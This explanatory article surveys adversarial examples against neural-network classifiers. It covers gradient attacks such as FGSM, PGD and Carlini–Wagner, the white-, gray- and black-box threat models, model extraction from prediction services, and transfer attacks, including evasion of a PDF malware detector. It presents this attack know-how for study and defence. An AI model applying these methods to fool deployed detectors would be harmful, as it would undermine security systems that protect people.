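# Black-box adversarial examples: fooling neural networks without seeing inside them

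## How an adversarial example is made when the model is known

An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it but a person would still classify it correctly. The alteration is called a perturbation. In 2013, researchers made barely visible changes to a set of photographs, and an image-recognition network then labelled all of them ostriches.

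The idea is older than deep learning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks, traces it to a 1988 paper by Kearns and Li and to 2004 work on linear classifiers in spam filters. In 2013, two groups independently found adversarial examples by following gradients. Biggio and colleagues worked on linear models, support vector machines and small neural networks. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, worked on deep image classifiers and coined the term "adversarial examples".

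Both groups could inspect everything inside the models they attacked, which makes their attacks white-box. A black-box attacker sees at most the model's outputs, and mainly lacks the gradient. Most black-box methods either compute the gradient on a different model or estimate it from the target's outputs, so it helps to understand the white-box calculation first.

### Classifier, loss and gradient

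A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. In MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, each image has 28 × 28 greyscale pixels, so the input x is a list of 784 numbers between 0 and 1, and the classes are the ten digits. Researchers also use CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes).

In the notation of Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, the network first computes one raw score per class. These scores are the logits, Z(x). A last function, the softmax, turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1:

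F(x) = softmax(Z(x))

The i-th of these numbers serves as the probability of class i, and the classifier answers with the class whose probability is highest.

The loss J(x, y) measures how badly the network does on an input x whose correct class is y. It is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to y. A probability of 0.99 for the correct class gives a loss of about 0.01, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6.

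Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights, meaning how fast the loss would change with a small change in each weight, and then moves the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss. An attacker leaves the weights alone and computes the gradient with respect to the input, written ∇ₓJ(x, y). For an image, this is one number per pixel. A large positive number means that brightening the pixel raises the loss quickly, and a large negative one means that darkening it does. Backpropagation, which training also uses, computes all of these numbers in one backward pass through the network, so a single attack step takes little compute.

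### The problem to solve

Chakraborty, Alam and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences*, a survey of the field, state the attacker's problem as a search for the smallest perturbation δ that changes the model's answer:

x′ = x + arg min { ‖δ‖ : F(x + δ) ≠ F(x) }

Here F is the model's answer and ‖δ‖ is the size of the perturbation. If the perturbation could be any size, the task would be trivial, because the attacker could swap in a different picture.

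For a linear classifier, the solution has an exact formula, because the boundary between two classes is flat and the nearest point on a flat surface can be calculated directly. A neural network has many layers with non-linear functions between them, and its boundaries bend in ways that nobody can solve for in closed form. The problem is also non-convex, so a search that always moves downhill may stop at a point that is better than all its neighbours but still far from the best one. Attacks on neural networks therefore approximate the solution.

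The answer also depends on how one measures size. Carlini and Wagner list three measures, or norms, in common use:

- L0 counts the pixels that differ.
- L2 is ordinary Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- L∞, the maximum norm, is the largest change to any single pixel.

The three measures can give very different results. Changing all 784 pixels of an MNIST image by 0.05 gives an L0 of 784, an L2 of 1.4 and a maximum norm of 0.05. Switching one pixel from 0 to 1 gives 1 on all three, so this change is far smaller by L0 but twenty times larger by the maximum norm. Carlini and Wagner do not claim that any of the measures matches human perception perfectly.

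Many attackers turn the problem round. They fix a perturbation budget ε in advance and look for the change within it that raises the loss most:

maximise J(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Nothing guarantees success here, because the budget may be too small for the image in question.

Attackers also differ in which error they are after. Chakraborty and colleagues list four goals, in rising order of difficulty, which come from Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*. With a stop sign as the example:

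1. Confidence reduction: the model still answers "stop sign", with a lower probability.
2. Misclassification: the model gives any other answer.
3. Targeted misclassification: the attacker produces some input, of whatever kind, that the model assigns to a chosen class such as "go sign". A pattern of speckles would do.
4. Source/target misclassification: the attacker makes the model read this particular stop sign as a go sign.

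Most of the literature uses only two terms. In an untargeted attack, the attacker seeks any wrong answer, and in a targeted attack, the attacker seeks a particular one, usually from a given starting image, as in the fourth goal. For a targeted attack, the condition F(x + δ) ≠ F(x) in the survey's formula becomes F(x + δ) = t, where t is the chosen class.

### A linear classifier by hand

A linear classifier can tell 3s from 7s by multiplying each pixel by a weight, adding up the results to get a score, and answering "3" if the score is positive and "7" if it is negative. Suppose each of the 784 weights is either +0.1 or −0.1, and the attacker may change each pixel's value by at most 0.05, a twentieth of the full range.

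To push the score down, the attacker darkens every pixel with a positive weight and brightens every pixel with a negative one. Each move lowers the score by 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, which is next to nothing. But all 784 moves push the same way:

784 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 3.92

An image that began with a score of +2 ends at −1.92. If the classifier converts scores to probabilities with the usual logistic function, its confidence in "3" falls from 88% to 13%. Random noise of the same size does almost nothing, because the pushes mostly cancel: if a coin toss decides each pixel's direction, the typical shift is about 0.14. (The figure of 3.92 assumes that every pixel has room to move. A pixel already at 0 cannot get darker.)

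Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) showed in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that, for a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, the worst perturbation of maximum norm ε shifts the score by εmn. The shift therefore grows with the number of pixels even when ε is fixed. When they attacked a logistic regression model that distinguished 3s from 7s, its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25. They argued that deep networks are vulnerable for the same reason, because they are built from nearly linear parts to make them easy to train.

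### Two steps, repeated

In a deep network, the attacker cannot get the worst direction directly from the weights. Chakraborty and colleagues divide the attack into two steps. The first, direction sensitivity estimation, measures how strongly the model's output reacts to a change in each input. The second, perturbation selection, uses those measurements to choose which inputs to change and by how much. If the model's output has not changed as desired, the attacker repeats both steps from the altered image, where the sensitivities may be quite different.

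Papernot and colleagues show how uneven these sensitivities can be with a toy two-input network that had learned the logical function AND. The network returned 0.11, close to "false", for the input (1, 0.37), but 0.95, close to "true", for (1, 0.43). Near (1, 0), the output hardly changed. An attacker who knows where the output changes sharply can therefore skip most of the search.

### Searching for the smallest change

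Szegedy and colleagues went after the minimum directly. For a target class t they posed the problem

minimise ‖δ‖₂ subject to F(x + δ) = t, with every pixel of x + δ between 0 and 1

(Chakraborty and colleagues print this formula without the norm, which leaves nothing to minimise.) The condition F(x + δ) = t is awkward for an optimiser, because the answer jumps from one class to another with no slope in between. Szegedy and colleagues therefore put a smooth penalty in its place:

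minimise c · ‖δ‖ + J(x + δ, t), with every pixel of x + δ between 0 and 1

The loss is now computed for the target class t, so lowering it makes t more probable, and the constant c sets how heavily distortion is penalised. They solved this with L-BFGS, a standard optimiser that uses successive gradients to estimate a function's curvature as well as its slope. They then searched for the value of c that gives the smallest perturbation that still reaches t. The procedure would be exact if the loss were convex, but it gives an approximation for a neural network.

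The approximation worked on every sample tested. One small MNIST network had a test error of 1.54%, but perturbations with a root mean square of 0.065 per pixel reduced its accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, about fifteen times larger, made the digits barely readable to people, yet the network still labeled about half of those images correctly. L-BFGS, however, takes a lot of computing time.

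Carlini and Wagner kept the penalty idea and changed the penalty. They compared seven candidates and found that cross-entropy, the usual choice, did worst. The best results came from working with the logits:

f(x′) = max( largest Z(x′)ᵢ among classes i ≠ t, minus Z(x′)ₜ ; −κ )

This is how far the highest score among the other classes exceeds the target's score. It becomes negative once the target scores highest, and the constant κ sets how large a lead the attacker wants the target to have. Their L0 and L2 attacks needed between a tenth and a half of the distortion of the best earlier attacks and never failed in their tests.

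The choice of penalty also matters for defences. Defensive distillation, a training method that had seemed to stop nearly all attacks, made the logits so large that the gradient of the usual loss became exactly zero in 32-bit arithmetic. Older attacks stalled because they had no direction to follow. Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded on every image, which showed that distillation had not removed the adversarial examples. A defence that hides the gradient but leaves the errors in place is an example of gradient masking.

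### The fast gradient sign method and its variants

Goodfellow and colleagues gave up the minimum for speed. For a small perturbation, the loss is roughly linear:

J(x + δ, y) ≈ J(x, y) + δ · ∇ₓJ(x, y)

This is the hand-worked example again with the gradient in place of the weights, and it has the same solution. Within a maximum-norm budget ε, the attacker moves every pixel by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

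x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

The method computes one gradient and takes one step, using only the sign of the gradient at each pixel. At a budget of 0.25 on MNIST, it raised the error rate of a simple softmax classifier to 99.9%. A maxout network, a stronger type of neural network, misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. MNIST images are nearly pure black and white, and people read the altered digits without trouble even at this budget.

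This method limits the maximum norm of the perturbation, meaning the largest change to any pixel, and changes nearly every pixel by the full amount allowed. Chakraborty and colleagues mistakenly write that it minimises the Euclidean distance between the original and the altered image. Carlini and Wagner note that it was not designed to find the closest adversarial example. For example, suppose an image has two pixels with weights 3 and 1, and the attacker needs to shift the score by 4. The sign method changes both pixels by 1, a Euclidean distance of 1.41. Changing the first by 1.2 and the second by 0.4 produces the same shift at a distance of only 1.26, though the largest change to a pixel rises from 1 to 1.2.

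A targeted version lowers the loss for a chosen class t, hence the minus sign:

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, t))

In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) targeted the class that the network considered least likely. They did this because an untargeted attack on ImageNet's 1,000 classes can produce an uninteresting mistake, such as confusing one breed of sled dog with another. Targeting the least likely class produces bigger mistakes, such as mistaking a dog for an aeroplane.

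They also repeated the step. Their basic iterative method starts from x₀ = x and takes many small steps of size α:

xₙ₊₁ = Clip( xₙ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₙ, y)) )

The Clip function cuts each pixel back to within ε of its original value and keeps it in the valid range. Kurakin and colleagues moved each pixel by 1 per step on the 0 to 255 scale, and used 20 steps when ε was 16. Because the attacker recomputes the gradient at each step, the path can follow the curvature of the loss, which a single long step cannot do.

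They ran the methods on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images against Inception v3, a Google image classifier. The one-step method halved the accuracy at the smallest perturbation budget. Accuracy then changed little until the budget reached about 32, and beyond that the noise was starting to ruin the pictures for people as well. The iterated methods made finer changes and reduced accuracy more at small budgets. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), by the same team, reports an error rate above 99% for the iterated least-likely-class attack.

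Carlini and Wagner also tested attacks on Inception v3, using 1,000 ImageNet images, and searched for the smallest budget at which each attack worked. Their results separate the effect of iteration from that of having a target. The table gives the success rate and, in brackets, the average maximum-norm change on a scale of 0 to 1.

| Attack | Any wrong class | Random target class | Least likely class |
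|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 100% (0.004) | 2% (0.064) | 0% |
| Iterated gradient sign | 100% (0.004) | 99% (0.01) | 98% (0.03) |
| Carlini and Wagner's L∞ attack | 100% (0.004) | 100% (0.006) | 100% (0.01) |

The crude method works as well as any other for an untargeted attack, but it nearly always fails for a targeted one. Iterating it makes it almost as effective as the best methods for targeted attacks. A change of 0.004 is about one brightness level out of 255.

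### Projected gradient descent

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the iterated attack in a more general form. They write S for the set of allowed perturbations and treat the attack as maximising the loss over S:

xₙ₊₁ = Π( xₙ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₙ, y)) )

The projection Π returns the nearest point within the budget. With a maximum-norm budget, this is the same clipping used in the basic iterative method. With an L2 budget, it shrinks any perturbation longer than ε back to length ε. Unlike the basic iterative method, Mądry and colleagues' version starts from a random point within the budget. They often restarted it many times and kept the result that was worst for the model.

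Researchers used random restarts to test whether projected gradient descent was missing stronger adversarial examples. They ran the attack on individual MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, from 100,000 starting points each. The runs ended at many points far apart from one another, but with very similar losses and no extreme outliers. The researchers therefore conjectured that no attacker who relies on gradients alone will do much better than projected gradient descent. The evidence comes from two collections of small images, and they accept that there could be isolated points with higher loss that gradients do not lead to.

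A defence can look stronger when it is tested with fewer attack steps. Mądry and colleagues used adversarial training, in which the model learns from adversarial examples with their correct labels, on a CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale. The network's accuracy was 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% against the one-step sign method, 50.0% against seven steps of projected gradient descent, and 45.8% against twenty steps. Testing only with the one-step method would have overstated its accuracy under attack by about ten percentage points. Networks trained only on one-step examples with a large budget showed no robustness to the iterated attack.

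### Changing only a few pixels

The sign methods touch nearly every pixel. Papernot and colleagues wanted to touch as few as possible, so they worked with L0, and for that they needed to know what each pixel does to each class separately. The loss gradient mixes the classes together. They computed the Jacobian instead, a table with the derivative of every output Fⱼ with respect to every input xᵢ. From it they built a saliency map, which scores each pixel i by how useful brightening it would be for reaching the target class t:

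S(x, t)[i] = 0 if ∂Fₜ/∂xᵢ < 0 or Σⱼ≠ₜ ∂Fⱼ/∂xᵢ > 0

S(x, t)[i] = (∂Fₜ/∂xᵢ) · |Σⱼ≠ₜ ∂Fⱼ/∂xᵢ| otherwise

The first line excludes any pixel that would lower the target's output or raise the combined output of the other classes. The second ranks the remaining pixels by the product of how much each would raise the target's output and how much it would lower the combined output of the others.

Few single pixels pass this test, so the algorithm looks at pairs. In an example from Papernot and colleagues, one pixel raises the target by 5 but also raises the other classes by 0.1, and a second lowers the other classes by 6 but also lowers the target by 0.5. Neither pixel passes alone, but together they raise the target by 4.5 and lower the other classes by 5.9, so the pair passes. The algorithm sets the best pair to full brightness, removes both pixels from the list, recomputes the Jacobian, and repeats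 until the network classifies the image as t or the number of altered pixels reaches a cap.

Papernot and colleagues made 270,000 attempts to get MNIST digits classified as each of the other nine digits, altering at most 14.5% of the pixels. They succeeded in 97.10% of cases, and a successful attempt altered 4.02% of the pixels on average, about 32 out of 784. Darkening pixels instead of brightening them worked only 64.7% of the time. They also recruited 349 participants online to check that the digits still looked right to people. Participants correctly named 95.3% of unaltered digits and about 90% of those with up to 14.29% of pixels altered. Above that level the figure fell to 71%, so some of the most heavily altered images hardly count as adversarial examples.

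The method changes few pixels but takes a lot of computation, because it compares all pairs of pixels. That is manageable with 784 pixels, but an ImageNet picture for Inception v3 has 299 × 299 pixels in three colours. Carlini and Wagner estimated that each step would take about 2³⁶ operations, so they recorded the method as failing on ImageNet. Their own L0 attack works in the opposite direction, starting with every pixel free to change and freezing the ones that matter least. It reached randomly chosen targets on MNIST with 16 altered pixels on average, where the saliency method needed 45 or more, and it also ran on ImageNet.

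## What the attacker knows: white-box, gray-box and black-box access

The attacks described so far all need the network's weights, which companies that sell access to a model usually keep secret. Without the weights, an attacker's options depend on what else they know or can find out. Researchers describe this in a threat model, which states the attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities.

### One white-box attacker and three black-box attackers

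A 2018 preprint survey by Chakraborty and colleagues sorts attackers by what they know. Chakraborty, Alam and colleagues (2021) published a journal version, *A survey on adversarial attacks and defences*, in *CAAI Transactions on Intelligence Technology*. The definitions, tables and gaps discussed below come from the preprint.

Besides adversarial examples, the preprint covers poisoning, where the attacker tampers with the training data, and exploratory attacks, where the attacker tries to learn about the model or its training data. A long final part describes nine kinds of defence. Most of the material is about deep networks, but some is about support vector machines, an older type of classifier.

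Chakraborty and colleagues define their attackers by reference to how the target model came about:

θ ← train(f, X, y, r)

Suppose a carmaker trains a network to read traffic signs. The model before training, including its type and number of layers, is f. X is a set of photographs and y their correct labels. Both come from a data distribution μ, which describes all the sign photographs that might turn up and how often each kind does. The training procedure also makes random choices, written r, such as the starting values of the weights. Training produces θ, the parameters of the finished model.

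Because of r, two training runs with the same design and the same photographs end with different parameters. An attacker who knows everything except r and θ can therefore train a model that closely resembles the target, but not an exact copy.

The white-box attacker knows the model f, the training procedure, the distribution μ and the parameters θ. The attacks in the previous section need only f and θ, since their formulas don't use the training data.

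The three black-box attackers lack θ, and they differ in what they have instead:

- **Non-adaptive.** This attacker knows only the distribution μ. They collect sign photographs of the same kind, choose a model f′ and a training procedure train′ of their own, and train a local model. They then run a white-box attack on the local model and show the results to the target. They get no answers from the target while preparing the attack.
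- **Adaptive.** This attacker knows nothing about the training process but can send the target any input x and receive its label y. They use the answers to label a carefully chosen set of inputs, train a surrogate model on these pairs, and attack the surrogate.
- **Strict.** This attacker has a collection of the target's inputs and outputs but cannot choose or alter the inputs. They might have a log from the car's camera, for example, showing each photograph and how the network read it. Chakraborty and colleagues expect this attack to work best with a large number of pairs.

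Choosing the inputs gives an attacker a considerable advantage. For example, suppose a series of pictures fades from a stop sign to a speed-limit sign, and the network's answer changes at a single point. An adaptive attacker can query the middle picture, see which half contains the change, and repeat with that half. Ten queries locate the change to within about a thousandth of the series. An attacker who had to pick all the pictures in advance would need about a thousand for the same precision. The strict attacker has to hope that the log contains some pictures close to the change.

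### The comparison with codebreaking

Chakraborty and colleagues compare the adaptive attack to a chosen-plaintext attack in cryptography and the strict attack to a known-plaintext attack. Plaintext is a message before encryption, and ciphertext is the encrypted result. In a known-plaintext attack, the codebreaker has some messages and their ciphertexts but did not choose the messages. In a chosen-plaintext attack, the codebreaker can choose messages and have them encrypted. For a classifier, the input corresponds to the plaintext, the label to the ciphertext, and the parameters θ to the secret key.

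The non-adaptive attacker has no counterpart in this comparison. This attacker is like a codebreaker who knows what kinds of messages people send but has never seen one encrypted with the key in question.

The comparison with cryptography describes access well, but it is a poor guide to how hard the attack is. A codebreaker usually wants the key, or at least the content of other messages, while the attacker on a classifier needs only one input that the target gets wrong and can often find it without learning θ. A classifier's answers also reveal more than a cipher's. A good cipher turns two nearly identical messages into ciphertexts with no visible relation, so a message and its ciphertext reveal nothing about similar messages. Because a good classifier gives similar pictures the same label, each answer is also evidence about nearby pictures, which the attacker can use to train a surrogate.

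Cryptographers can also often prove that a cipher is secure under stated conditions. Vassilev and colleagues point out in the NIST taxonomy that the widely used machine-learning algorithms have no comparable proofs.

### Problems with the survey's scheme

A black-box attacker can train a local model or work from queries alone. Chakraborty and colleagues call training a local model the attacker's main objective, but their table comparing black-box and white-box attacks lists greedy local search as the black-box strategy. In this search, which needs no local model, the attacker changes the input and approximates the gradient from how the output responds. For example, the attacker might alter a few pixels, keep the change if the network's confidence in "stop sign" falls, and undo it otherwise.

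The same table describes black-box attackers as people who can observe the network's output on inputs they have probed. This fits only the adaptive attacker, because the non-adaptive attacker observes no outputs before the attack and the strict attacker observes outputs but does no probing. The text and the table therefore cover different sets of attackers. A local search fits none of the three definitions in full, because it has the adaptive attacker's access but does not use the surrogate that the adaptive definition also requires.

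The scheme is also hard to apply to the 2016 work of Tramèr and colleagues, who showed how to extract models from online prediction services, including Amazon's. Chakraborty and colleagues list this work as non-adaptive in their overview of threat models but call the same attacks "strict" in the text. Neither label fits, because a non-adaptive attacker sends no queries and a strict attacker can't choose what to send, while the extraction attacker does both.

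The mathematics of the extraction shows why such distinctions matter. A logistic regression model with d inputs has d weights w and one constant b. It returns the probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

which one can rearrange as

ln( p / (1 − p) ) = w·x + b

The attacker chose x and the service returned p, so each query gives one linear equation in d + 1 unknowns, and d + 1 random queries are normally enough to solve for all of them. For a model that classifies 784-pixel images of digits, that means 785 queries. The attacker then has the exact parameters, although Chakraborty and colleagues write that a black-box attacker does not try to learn them.

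The calculation works only if the service returns p with enough precision. If it returns only the label, each query reveals only whether w·x + b is positive or negative. The attacker then gets an inequality instead of an equation and needs many more queries to determine the weights. The survey's three definitions do not distinguish between these cases, because they refer to the output or label y without specifying whether the attacker also sees probabilities.

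Chakraborty and colleagues also set no limit on the number of queries, so their scheme puts an attacker who can make a hundred queries in the same class as one who can make a million. They do note elsewhere that a large number of queries makes an attacker easier to detect.

### The NIST taxonomy of 2025

The NIST taxonomy, published in March 2025, fills some of these gaps. Vassilev and colleagues separate an attacker's knowledge from their capabilities, which are what they can do or control. Making adversarial examples requires control over the model's inputs. Query access is another capability, while knowledge of the architecture or training data is classed separately, as knowledge.

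Vassilev and colleagues distinguish three levels of knowledge. A white-box attacker knows the whole system, including the training data, the architecture and the hyperparameters, which are settings such as the number of layers or the learning rate. They accept that this is a very strong assumption. Its main use is to test a system against the worst possible attacker. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system, but may be able to query the model through the same interface as any customer. A gray-box attacker's knowledge falls anywhere between these two levels.

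The taxonomy then splits black-box evasion attacks, the ones that use adversarial examples, according to what the target returns:

- In a score-based attack, the attacker receives confidence scores or logits, and can use them to estimate the gradient.
- In a decision-based attack, the attacker receives only the final label. This is the label-only setting.

Transfer attacks, in which the attacker makes adversarial examples on a different model, have their own section. This avoids the contradiction in the 2018 survey, because an attacker no longer has to train a local model to count as black-box.

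The two documents use "adaptive" differently. For Chakraborty and colleagues, an adaptive attacker chooses queries based on earlier answers. Vassilev and colleagues use the word for an attacker who knows which defence is in place and designs the attack around it. An adaptive attacker in the NIST sense may have full white-box access and never query the deployed system.

Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical kind, because these attacks need only the interfaces available for normal use. Real attackers may not need the methods in this literature. Their taxonomy describes a study of a commercial detector of phishing web pages, in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had made them by cropping, masking or blurring images, without any optimisation.

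### What "gray-box" means

In their 2018 survey, Chakraborty and colleagues mention gray-box attacks only in passing. They report that compressing images as JPEGs did better than several other defences in black-box, gray-box and white-box settings, but they never define "gray-box". Other researchers define it in ways that are hard to reconcile.

*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Deep Learning* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) defines a gray-box attacker as one who knows the target's architecture but not its weights. This attacker trains a surrogate model with the same architecture, attacks the surrogate, and can also query the target. Ren and colleagues expect a gray-box attacker to do better than a black-box attacker, who has to guess the architecture.

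*Defending against Adversarial Attack towards Deep Neural Networks via Collaborative Multi-task Training* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2018) assumes a gray-box attacker who knows far more. This attacker knows the architecture, the parameters and the method of defence, and lacks only the defence's parameters. They don't need a surrogate because they can compute gradients on the target.

How much protection the remaining secret gives depends on the defence. Wang and colleagues added a second output to their network. They paired each class with the one that attacks on it were least likely to reach, and trained the second output to answer with that partner. The system rejects an image as adversarial if the two answers do not match a known pair. An attacker who doesn't know about the second output will change the first answer and probably break the pair, but one who knows about both outputs can combine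 their losses and try to change both answers at once. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this can work and add another connection between the outputs to make it harder.

The paper contradicts itself about whether the gray-box attacker knows about the defence. In the threat model, the attacker knows the defence method. In a later passage, the attacker is unaware that any defence exists, but in the next subsection they have access to the mechanism again. The difference matters a great deal because a good detection rate against someone unaware of the second output is weak evidence about someone who knows of it.

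More recent papers add further meanings:

- In *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025), a gray-box attacker may know the architecture, the hyperparameters or part of the training data, but does not have full access to parameters or gradients. Wang and colleagues' attacker would not qualify.
- *SoK: The Security-Safety Continuum of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) concerns models that handle several kinds of input, such as images and text. There the attacker may know which encoder the system uses, meaning the component that turns an image into numbers for the rest of the model, or which common defences it has. This is a realistic case, since developers often build on shared or public components.
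- *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models* (2025) deals with attackers who want to know whether a given record was in the training data. Its gray-box attacker can query the model and also holds a portion of that data. The survey adds that some research described as black-box really uses this setting.
- In *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (2024), anyone who queries the target counts as gray-box, and the term black-box is reserved for transfer attacks.

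The last of these definitions has some logic, because the target's answers are information about the target, and a transfer attacker who sends no queries doesn't have that information. But under this definition, an attacker with only an ordinary customer's access to a prediction service counts as gray-box. It also moves both of NIST's classes of black-box evasion attack, score-based and decision-based, out of the black-box category.

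The boundaries of the NIST definition are also awkward. Vassilev and colleagues' examples of gray-box attackers include someone who knows the model and its parameters but not the training data, even though that person can run every attack in the previous section at full strength. They also include someone with data distributed identically to the training data, which is almost exactly the survey's non-adaptive attacker, whom Chakraborty and colleagues class as black-box.

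The same attacker can therefore fall into different categories, depending on whose definitions one uses:

| What the attacker has | One classification | Another classification |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the target and nothing else | Black-box (Vassilev and colleagues) | Gray-box (*Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years*) |
| Data from the training distribution, no queries | Black-box (Chakraborty and colleagues) | Gray-box (Vassilev and colleagues) |
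| All parameters, but not the training data | White-box (Ren and colleagues) | Gray-box (Vassilev and colleagues) |

These distinctions matter because developers often test a defence against only one kind of attacker. Ren and colleagues note that many defences that withstand black-box and gray-box attacks fail against a white-box attacker who adapts to them. Adaptive white-box attacks defeated seven of nine heuristic defences presented at one machine-learning conference in 2018.

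### Classifying attacks by what they assume

Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks*, collected 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers and sorted them along four separate dimensions instead of using the colour labels.

Attackers differ in how freely they can query the target before submitting the final adversarial example. Someone who writes malware may have no way to test it on the victim's detection system. At the other extreme, a company may ship its model to customers inside a secure enclave, a protected part of a processor that hides the parameters. The owner of the hardware can then send unlimited queries. Most attackers can send only a limited number, because queries cost money, services limit their rate, and heavy use arouses suspicion.

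A query may return the label alone, the scores of the k most likely classes ("top-k"), or the scores of all classes.

**Quality of data.** Suya and colleagues distinguish between no, partial and complete overlap of the attacker's own data with the target's training data. They compare the distributions of the two datasets, not individual images.

**Quantity of data.** Does the attacker start with enough data to train a useful model?

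An attacker who downloads a public ImageNet classifier may hold no training images, but if the target also learned from ImageNet, the attacker still benefits from the shared data. Suya and colleagues therefore record such an attacker as having no data of their own, and grade the overlap between the downloaded model's training data and the target's. Under this rule, much of the research on transfer attacks counts as complete overlap, the most favourable case for the attacker. Attacks can succeed considerably less often without that overlap.

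The four dimensions produce 24 combinations, and Suya and colleagues found no published attack for 12 of them, including some that describe ordinary situations. None of the 164 attacks assumed plenty of data with little or no overlap, although they think this may be the most relevant case in practice. Few attackers can sample from a company's private training data, but any of them can gather large numbers of vaguely similar images from the internet.

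Top-k feedback, in which the attacker sees scores for only the most likely classes, was almost as neglected. Only one of the attacks was explicitly designed for it, although many commercial services return scores this way. Clarifai, an image-recognition company, returned scores for at most 200 classes.

Suya and colleagues tried to improve on it by adapting the Square Attack, a random search that normally relies on scores for all classes, to work with the top score alone. With up to 100,000 queries per targeted attack, their version clearly beat the existing top-k method. But SignFlip, a label-only attack that ignores the score, mostly beat theirs. More information should help an attacker, so this result probably reflects how little work had gone into top-k attacks rather than the value of a score.

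The gap between labels and full scores is much larger. Suya and colleagues report that the best label-only attack succeeds 20% of the time with a limit of 10,000 queries, compared with nearly 100% for attacks that see all the scores. Vassilev and colleagues, however, write that recent black-box techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. The difference may be partly because Suya and colleagues used targeted attacks, which are harder than untargeted ones.

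### An unequal comparison

Grouping attacks by their assumptions also exposes unfair comparisons. Tashiro and colleagues proposed ODS-RGF, an attack that estimates the target's gradient from queries and uses four surrogate models to choose promising directions. In their comparison, it needed fewer queries than the Square Attack, which uses no surrogates.

Suya and colleagues gave the older method the same four surrogates. They first made adversarial examples on the surrogates and tried them on the target. They started the Square Attack only where these examples failed. They called the combination Hybrid-Square.

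| Attack | Uses the surrogates | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | No | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | Yes | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Hybrid-Square | Yes | 100% | 117 |

ODS-RGF needed about half as many queries as the plain Square Attack, but more than ten times as many as Hybrid-Square. Its advantage over the plain Square Attack came from the extra models, and Hybrid-Square, a simpler method, made better use of them. Hybrid-Square combines transfer with queries, so it does not fit neatly under either of the NIST taxonomy's headings.

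Computing time is another resource that the access categories don't cover. Researchers usually compare transfer attacks after a fixed number of steps, but an attacker working on their own computer has little reason to stop there. When Suya and colleagues let one targeted transfer attack run beyond the customary 40 steps, its success rate rose from under 20% to nearly 80%. They also found that one method did slightly worse than another with the same number of steps but better with the same running time, because each of its steps took about half as long. They recommend comparing attacks by running time.

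### What each attacker sees

The table below lists the main types of attacker by what they can see of the target. "Not specified" means the definition does not cover that point. The query column lists the queries the attacker can make while preparing the adversarial example, excluding the final attempt.

| Attacker | Parameters | Architecture | Training data | Scores | Labels | Number of queries |
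|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box (Chakraborty and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Distribution | Yes | Yes | Unlimited, on the attacker's own copy |
| Gray-box (Wang and colleagues) | Yes, except the defence's | Yes | Not specified | Yes | Yes | Unlimited for the model without its defence |
| Gray-box (Ren and colleagues) | No | Yes | Not specified | Not specified | Yes | Allowed, no number given |
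| Non-adaptive black-box (Chakraborty and colleagues) | No | No | Distribution | No | No | None |
| Strict black-box (Chakraborty and colleagues) | No | No | Only the inputs in the collected pairs, which may come from elsewhere | Not specified | Yes, for inputs chosen by others | None of the attacker's own |
| Adaptive black-box (Chakraborty and colleagues) | No | No | No | Not specified | Yes | Allowed, no number given |
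| Score-based black-box (Vassilev and colleagues) | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Limited in practice, often to thousands or fewer |
| Label-only black-box (Vassilev and colleagues) | No | No | No | No | Yes | Limited in practice, with more needed than for score-based attacks |

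## The first measurements of transfer between models

The non-adaptive attacker described by Chakraborty and colleagues never queries the target, so the attack can succeed only if an adversarial example made on another model also fools the target. Researchers call this transferability, and the share of examples that fool the target is the transfer rate. The first measurements, between 2013 and 2016, used PDF files and handwritten digits.

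### Evading a PDF malware detector

*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, published at a conference in 2013 and posted online in 2017) describes attacks on classifiers that separate malicious PDF files from harmless ones. The classifiers counted how often each of about 100 keywords occurred in a file and computed a score from the counts. The attacker wanted to lower a malicious file's score until the file passed as harmless. Removing an object from a PDF can corrupt the file, so the attacker could only add keywords, at most 50 of them.

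One version of the attacker had full knowledge of the classifier. The other knew which keywords the classifier counted and what type of algorithm it used, but had neither the trained model nor its training data. This second attacker trained a surrogate of the same type on 100 files, a fifth of the number used to train the target, and followed the surrogate's gradient.

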